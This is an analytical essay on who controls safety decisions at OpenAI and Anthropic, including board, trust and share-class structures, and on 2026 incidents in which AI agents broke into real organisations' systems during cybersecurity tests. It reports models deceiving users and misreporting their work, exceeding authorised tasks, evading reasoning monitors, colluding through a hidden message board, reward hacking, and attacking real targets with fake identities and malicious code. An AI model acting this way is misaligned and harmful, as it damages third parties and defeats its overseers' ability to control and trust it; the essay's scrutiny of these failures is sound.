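In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both attorneys general supervise charities and could have sued to block the change, so they had more influence over it than most of OpenAI's investors did.

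OpenAI completed a revised plan on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation can receive more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The plan removed the caps on investors' profits.

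The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- The Foundation keeps its power over who sits on OpenAI Group's board.
- On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
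- The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but may attend its board meetings and see the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not also serve on OpenAI Group's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The rule about safety is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, because OpenAI's directors may not weigh shareholders' returns at all when they decide a safety question. Its effect will depend largely on what counts as a safety question. Executives could describe a launch date as a commercial matter, for example, and outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it. The attorneys general are the obvious people to enforce the rule, but they can act only on what they find out.

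The other weakness is that the two boards are nearly the same. When the restructuring took effect, Altman and everyone else on the Foundation's board except the committee's chair also sat on OpenAI Group's board. A director who had approved a launch on one board would have to change position to stop it on the other. The Foundation also has most of its wealth in OpenAI shares. Its directors hope to spend that money on good causes, so even a conscientious director has a reason to want the company to grow.

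Under the new agreement, Microsoft lost the right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and expanded them to cover models built after AGI. Microsoft's earlier rights to the technology had helped it undo the board's decision in 2023. The nonprofit's board could also no longer decide alone whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such claim.

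### Who can overrule the safety staff

The Safety and Security Committee included Altman and several employees when it began in May 2024. In September OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee with the authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Altman left the committee, and a spokesperson declined to comment on why, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025).

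The group's four members have strong credentials, and at least one, D'Angelo, had shown he was willing to oppose management when he voted to dismiss Altman the year before. But Kolter was the only AI researcher among them, and all four had other commitments. They would mostly have to judge a model from tests that OpenAI's staff had chosen and run.

The Safety Advisory Group does the more detailed work. Its members are OpenAI staff, whom the company did not name when it described the group in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the group's role in deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group reads both and recommends that the company release the model, test it further or improve its safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides.

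Executives can therefore override the group. They can also decide without waiting for its advice, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Executives appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, so a member who objected too often might not be reappointed. However, employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for an executive to ignore a warning quietly.

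The committee of directors can review the executives' decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the committee belongs to the Foundation and that deployment decisions still follow the 2025 procedure.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI staff chosen by the company's leadership | Recommend approval, more testing or stronger safeguards |
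| OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive or a person he designates | Decide, with or without the group's advice |
| Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the Foundation, with a chair from outside OpenAI Group's board | Require safeguards or halt the release |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Mostly the same people as OpenAI Group's board | Replace OpenAI Group's directors |

This is clearer than anything Google has published about Gemini, because an outsider can tell who decides and who may reverse the decision. But the committee can only reverse a decision it knows about, and launches happen quickly. The directors who learned about the Bing test in a hallway had even broader legal powers than the committee has now.

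The framework also has two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. OpenAI, like Google, may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. But OpenAI says, as Google does not, that it will do so only if it announces the change publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This should prevent OpenAI from copying the least careful company, if it judges the competitor's safeguards fairly.

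In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The page is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence for the details. Spreading the work could bring testers closer to the people who build the models, but it could also leave nobody responsible for catching risks that the separate groups miss.

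### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, set a high standard for its successor. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and the company delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's best-aligned model so far. One test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

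On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled its plan to put an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking with them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks.

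The model was better in other ways. For example, it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called that fault "model laziness". A model that works harder to finish a task may also be more likely to ignore limits that get in its way, so the improvement and the faults could be related. Jain said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, and that the model had not quite met the company's standard for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

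OpenAI therefore had people who could find these problems and someone with the authority to act on them. Neither Jain's public comments nor the press reports identify who made the decision. Under the company's procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation, and Altman or someone he had designated would have decided. Nothing suggests that the Safety and Security Committee had to force management to cancel the launch. If it did not, the decision is good evidence about OpenAI's safety performance but little evidence of the nonprofit's power, since a company with no nonprofit above it could have made the same choice. Zuckerberg claimed to have made a similar choice at Meta that month.

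OpenAI also had reasons to be careful that were unrelated to its legal structure. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it had paused training its most capable models after another incident in September. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It would have been a bad time to release a model that exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done.

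The decision had a commercial cost, though probably not a large one. OpenAI gave up the launch on the eve of its annual developer conference, the same day that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. But customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. It also kept the underlying model for further training, so the money already spent was not wasted. The test would be harder if OpenAI had nothing comparable to sell and was losing customers to a competitor.

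### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

After a seven-week wait, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then it had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. It also charged 20% less for the model than for GPT-6 Astra. By its own account, then, the delay had done little to hurt its competitive position.

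It is less clear that OpenAI had fixed the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the GPT-6.2 system card, which describes the model's results on most alignment tests as similar to those of GPT-6 Astra. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Jain had given poor reporting as one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Without scores for the shelved model, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 was much more honest than GPT-6.1 or whether OpenAI had accepted a milder form of the same fault.

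OpenAI also disclosed that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak during development, and that it had responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they would refuse. It also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores could hide worse behaviour, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. He is right that a good score now means less, but the scores alone do not show that the model's behaviour has become worse.

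GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had offered to the public that reached the High level for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a model at this level helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving every one of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI said it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and restricted the versions of the model that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests.

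OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, several of which are unflattering. The release also shows how much discretion its executives have. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the executives decide what is sufficient. A model can be less honest in its reports than the one it replaces and still pass. The Safety and Security Committee could have demanded more, but there is no public sign of what it thought of GPT-6.2 Astra.

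### The postponed stock-market listing

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft share prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026, so the public cannot yet read how it describes the Foundation's powers or Microsoft's rights. Outsiders have used Anthropic's prospectus to argue in detail about who controls that company, but anyone studying OpenAI still depends on court records, the attorneys general's conditions and what the company chooses to disclose.

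When it filed, OpenAI said that some of what it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. In September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it had a lot to do on safety and alignment, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). He later said that the company would not hurry to list until it could make "confident safety decisions", as Marketplace reported in *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

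Safety may well have influenced the timing, but it was probably not the only reason. In August, a month before Altman's comments, chief financial officer Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it could afford to wait.

OpenAI depends on investors even as a private company. It lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace, and has to keep raising money from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and others. These investors cannot vote out OpenAI's directors, but they can refuse to invest in the next round, which gives them influence over a board that has to cover such a large loss. Going public would give OpenAI access to more potential investors, so it would depend less on any one of them. It would also require the company to publish its finances and explain in detail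 who can overrule whom.

The listing could also weaken the Foundation if OpenAI changed its voting rules to satisfy new shareholders. The attorneys general would receive advance notice of any significant change to those rules. In 2025, they persuaded OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control when its board had been prepared to give up that control.

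## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and a stock-market listing

Anthropic listed its shares while OpenAI waited to list its own. They began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 each, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, started the company in 2021 and wanted to raise money from investors without letting them decide how careful the company should be. Under their arrangement, a trust run by outsiders elects most of the board, and the founders together control the shareholder vote on most other matters.

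Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that stability was a key aim of the design, but that she could imagine a similar crisis there.

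### The five classes of share

A company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share. Classes A and N carry a claim on profits, while the other three carry only voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
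| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
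| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the single Class F share. Any four founders can therefore decide a general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. The founders' ordinary shares give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they have about 61% of the vote.

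The founders' share will eventually expire. If the company that holds it has fewer than three founders as members for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels Classes F and E without paying for them, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Four founders could leave without triggering the rule, and two of the remaining three could then direct a majority of the general vote.

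After the founders' share expires, ordinary shareholders will decide general votes. They still won't be able to replace the board quickly, because its directors will be split into three groups and serve three-year terms. The Standard noted that companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to address a weakness in the public benefit corporation. This legal form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but shareholders normally elect the directors, and most shareholders want profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as the company's main innovation because it changes who elects the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* suggests that this change could give the company's leaders a reason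 to test models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being first to market.

In late 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors. According to Zinner, it has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026. The trust still cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, but it could elect four directors willing to do so.

The trust has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew any number of times. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Investors have no part in the choice. The founders have no formal vote, though Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the seven founders, sits on the committee that receives the notice.

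### A disagreement over delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The founders want to launch it next week, but the trustees want to wait three months for better safeguards. The trustees cannot order a delay themselves, so they have to rely on the board.

The trust elects four directors, and the founders can choose the other three through the general vote. However, one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval, according to Zinner. If the founders control the committee that gives this approval, which is the less favourable case for the trust, that director will probably be someone both sides find acceptable and will have the deciding vote.

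| What the fourth director does | Votes to delay | Votes to launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust | 4 | 3 | The model waits |
| Sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | The model launches |
| Leaves, and the seat stays empty | 3 | 3 | Neither side has a majority |

The last row could easily follow from the second. The trust could remove a director who had sided with the founders, but it could not fill the seat until the committee accepted a replacement. With the board tied, the founders would win if executives could launch a model without the board's approval, as they can at most companies. Otherwise, the model would wait. Version 2 of Anthropic's safety policy left release decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to inform the board and the trust.

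Real directors might not vote so predictably. They owe their duties to the company, not to whoever elected them. A director elected by the trust might accept the founders' view of the risk because the founders know the models much better, and one elected by the founders might vote to wait after seeing alarming test results. Still, the trust is in a stronger position than the DeepMind Health reviewers were.

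### Overriding the trust

If the trust won the vote, the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove the directors it had elected. They would have to change the trust's powers.

From the start, Anthropic has allowed shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. It disclosed this in 2023 but did not publish the details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the company's charter at the time, obtained from the state of Delaware. That charter required a special level of shareholder support, called the "Transfer Approval Threshold", for any change to the trust. The follow-up found nothing new that was alarming but said the original concerns still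 stood.

Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support, that would explain why Anthropic created Class E. The listing would then have made the trust safer from investors, since public shareholders could not overrule it without the founders. But it would also have given people who work for the company the power to override the trust.

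The employees would then decide the outcome of a serious dispute. At OpenAI in 2023, most employees took the chief executive's side against the board. Anthropic's staff own shares that could lose value in a long delay, and most staff know the founders better than the trustees. But many joined because they were worried about AI, and the founders would have to ask them openly to weaken a body that exists to protect the company's mission. The trust would probably keep the employees' support if it delayed a model by three months and explained the danger, but it might well lose that support if its directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

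### The pledge to pause

The trust's majority on the board did not preserve Anthropic's best-known safety promise. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major AI developer. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and level 3 covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each level required stronger security and safeguards than the one below.

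If Anthropic's models became more powerful before the matching safeguards were ready, its original policy required it to pause training until they were. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

The policy affected at least one important launch. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. But version 2 of the policy, published in October 2024, had already broadened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to relax its requirements if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and urged the US government to regulate.

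Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on openness. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals for safety work, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. It separately lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry should take.

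Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that its tests were often too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without help from others. The argument about competitors is the most important. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the public faces much the same danger, and the careful developer has less influence over what happens next.

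Critics reply that a pledge to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic knew in 2023 that competitors might not stop, and it made the promise anyway. It then withdrew the promise as its models approached the levels where it might have had to keep it. The old policy also gave staff a deadline for safeguards, which had to be ready before the next model could go ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time he was worried that danger could now increase gradually without any single moment that alarmed people.

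The new condition will rarely apply. Leading developers tend to release comparable models within weeks or months of each other, so Anthropic could nearly always say that it had no significant lead. The Risk Reports may make the company more open about the dangers it accepts and they give critics something specific to challenge, but they do not require it to stop.

Pressure from investors is unlikely to be the main explanation. Anthropic had no public shareholders in February 2026, and its policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. The trust gained the right to elect a board majority that month, and there is no public sign that it objected. Developers with quite different owners also weakened their pledges. The trustees may have agreed with Kaplan's argument, in which case competition influenced the board even though it was protected from investors.

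### Suppliers that own shares

Amazon and Google are two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, but their Class N shares give them no say in general votes. Shares that either company sells to an unrelated buyer generally become Class A shares, which do have votes. The founders would still keep control, because Class A shares together always have 49.9% of the vote.

The two companies could still put pressure on Anthropic as business partners. In 2025, 47% of its revenue came through their cloud platforms, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, summarising Reuters reporting. Both also supply Anthropic with computing power, and Google's Gemini competes with Claude. In a dispute with Google, Anthropic could therefore lose customers, computing power and future investment at the same time.

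More suppliers became shareholders at the listing. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale. Zinner found that part of this was money Anthropic had already arranged to receive. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced the later financing it had promised by the same amount. AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier commitment to invest as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. AMD could invest up to $2.5 billion more if Anthropic reaches further milestones, so a pause that slowed chip installation could delay that investment.

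Anthropic's computing bills are probably a greater obstacle to a pause than its suppliers' stakes in the company. 24 Chasa reported that Anthropic's October filing disclosed at least $518 billion of spending on computing over ten years. About 80% of that falls under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for even if it does not use all the capacity. If Anthropic delayed a model, it would lose the income from selling it and save very little on computing.

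The listing has made it easier for Anthropic to afford a delay in releasing a model. Anthropic expected the public offering and the private sale to raise about $117 billion after fees, and Mowshowitz calculated that it already had $131 billion on hand in October. The two sums together are more than three times the contractual payments due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic could probably hold back a model for several months without running short of cash, especially since it would still earn money from its older models.

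### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warns investors in its registration statement that safety may cost them money. Pursuing its public benefit could lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reported. Its decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

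The filing also warns that an AI catastrophe could cause more damage than Anthropic could insure against. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so people outside the company would bear most of the damage. That is a good reason not to leave safety decisions to shareholders. Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026, so the danger is not purely theoretical.

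Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that public benefit status could lead some investors to value the shares less. But according to Financer, Anthropic sold 980 million shares in the public offering instead of the planned 825 million, at $83 each, above its announced range of $70 to $78. Investors may have thought that a careful company was worth more in the long run. They may also have read the warnings and concluded that Anthropic would seldom give up much profit for safety.

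Parts of the filing support the second view. Mowshowitz complained that it played down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also found that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A long pause would interrupt that work. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* adds that Anthropic listed competitive pressure among the things that could draw it away from its mission.

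These warnings do not commit Anthropic to anything. Legally, they mainly protect the company, because investors who knew it might sacrifice profit will find it harder to sue if it does.

The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue to defend the company's mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to challenge how a public benefit corporation's directors have balanced their duties must normally own at least 2% of its shares together. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's last private funding round, reported in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2% would have been worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, or roughly 24,000 shares at the offer price. A charity or a group of worried investors could afford that. They would probably lose, though, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision and have no personal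 interest in the outcome.

### Whom the structure protects

Supporters can argue that this structure protects safety decisions from investor pressure. If Anthropic holds back a profitable model, shareholders who object can sell their shares but cannot replace the board. Power is also less concentrated than at SpaceX or Meta, since Dario Amodei needs three other founders to control the general vote and still cannot elect a majority of the directors. The founders have less to gain from a rushed launch than most executives in their position, because they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. But each held shares and options worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so the remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion.

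Anthropic has also made some expensive decisions, such as keeping its restrictions on military use when its competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms. This fits the argument that protected leaders can afford to refuse a customer, but the founders might have refused even without the trust.

The same rules would protect the founders if they became reckless, because other shareholders could not outvote them. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that their special voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own, and that new shares cannot dilute it. The seven have worked together for years, and two are brother and sister, so they may be slow to challenge one another. The trust is the main check on the founders, but like OpenAI's board, it depends on management for much of what it knows about the models.

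The trust may also lack the knowledge to question what it is told. Its first five members included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, according to an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thought the trust still looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

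The board's safety and risk committee has a similar gap. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know a lot about testing dangerous products before selling them, and people with these backgrounds may be very good at choosing directors or noticing conflicts of interest. But a dispute over a model could depend on whether it behaved well because it recognised a test. Without independent advice, the trustees and the committee would have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers, who include several of the founders.

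The trustees could improve this themselves. One of their five seats was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. They could fill it with another alignment researcher by majority vote, and would only have to notify the board's committee first.

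## The incidents of 2026 at developers with different owners

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have very different owners, all acknowledged that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a developer asks a model to attack a practice target, usually with some safeguards turned off, to find out how dangerous the model could be.

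### What the agents did

OpenAI had the largest incident. In July it assigned tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, to break into practice programs. It intended them to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. METR thought they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their task.

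Anthropic's models got into outside systems in four incidents, all during tests built by Irregular, a security contractor based in Tel Aviv. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

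Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests that Irregular ran with internet access left on. It guessed a password in one case and used login details exposed online in the other two. Google said Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Meta had already disclosed a similar incident involving Irregular, although Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* gives no dates for it.

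The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) differed because AISI gave the models internet access on purpose. It ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to a statement quoted by Cyber Daily. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. These totals do not give a failure rate for either model, because AISI may have run one more often than the other.

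Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). When AISI later made it explicit that a real person was on the other side, the model attacked just as often, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*.

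### How long each incident stayed hidden

When a company gave only the month of an incident, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays. "Late July" means 21 to 31 July.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester learned of it | When it became public | Who made it public | Days to discover | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 | 1 |
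| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 85–114 for the earliest | 6 |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic | 182–242 | 9–39 |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | 51–91 | 49–59 |
| Meta: incident involving Irregular | No date given | No date given | Before 18 September | Meta | Unknown | Unknown |
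| AISI: tests of several models | July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI | Same day for the activity that raised the alarm | 7 |

OpenAI's nine-day delay was shorter than the other developers' delays, but the company had missed earlier chances to find the problem. OpenAI's technical report says its agents began leaving one another messages in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 55 days to understand how serious the problem was.

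OpenAI also learned of its role almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI promptly went public the next day, but it could hardly have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

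Anthropic had more choice about whether to go public. It managed to reach two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed anything. It still published an account within six days of finding the incidents, though it had only started looking because of OpenAI's announcement. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) describes how outsiders later identified the harmful software from public traces, so Anthropic might not have been able to keep the incidents secret indefinitely.

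Google kept its incidents from the public for at least seven weeks after Irregular told it about them, and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. It said that Gemini had done no damage, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws in its systems. Google did tell the US authorities and the three companies, which were at most direct risk, but not telling the public left people with the impression that fewer developers had this problem than did.

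### Why the failures happened under every kind of owner

A nonprofit, a trust, a parent company and a controlling founder all failed to prevent a break-in, but this is weaker evidence that ownership matters little than it would be if the incidents were independent. Anthropic, Google and Meta all used the contractor Irregular, and both Anthropic and Google had a test in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one. If Irregular's mistakes caused the failures at all three developers, those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Hindustan Times also links Irregular to an incident that OpenAI disclosed, although the Hugging Face attack began on OpenAI's own systems.

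Developers also train their models in similar ways. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded when it succeeds at a task. This training can lead to reward hacking, and a model that cheats on flawed tasks may then learn to cheat more generally.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that had allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. None of the publicly available Claude models tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. This suggests that flawed training tasks can make such break-ins much more likely, whoever owns the developer.

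Even without a parent company, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them by the spring of 2026. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. Ownership could still affect how many flawed tasks a developer uses, because an impatient owner might not give staff time to check them.

The incidents also do not show how often each developer's models misbehave. Anthropic's first review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, about one in 23,500. Neither Gulf News nor Hindustan Times gives a comparable total for Google, so ownership could affect the rate of failure without anyone outside the companies being able to tell.

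### Detection and disclosure

Ownership may make more difference to what happens after a failure. Google's conduct fits this idea, since a large company with a valuable reputation might be expected to avoid announcing an embarrassment that caused no damage, and Google did not announce its incident. But Meta, which also makes its money from advertising, disclosed its incident before the Journal reported on Google.

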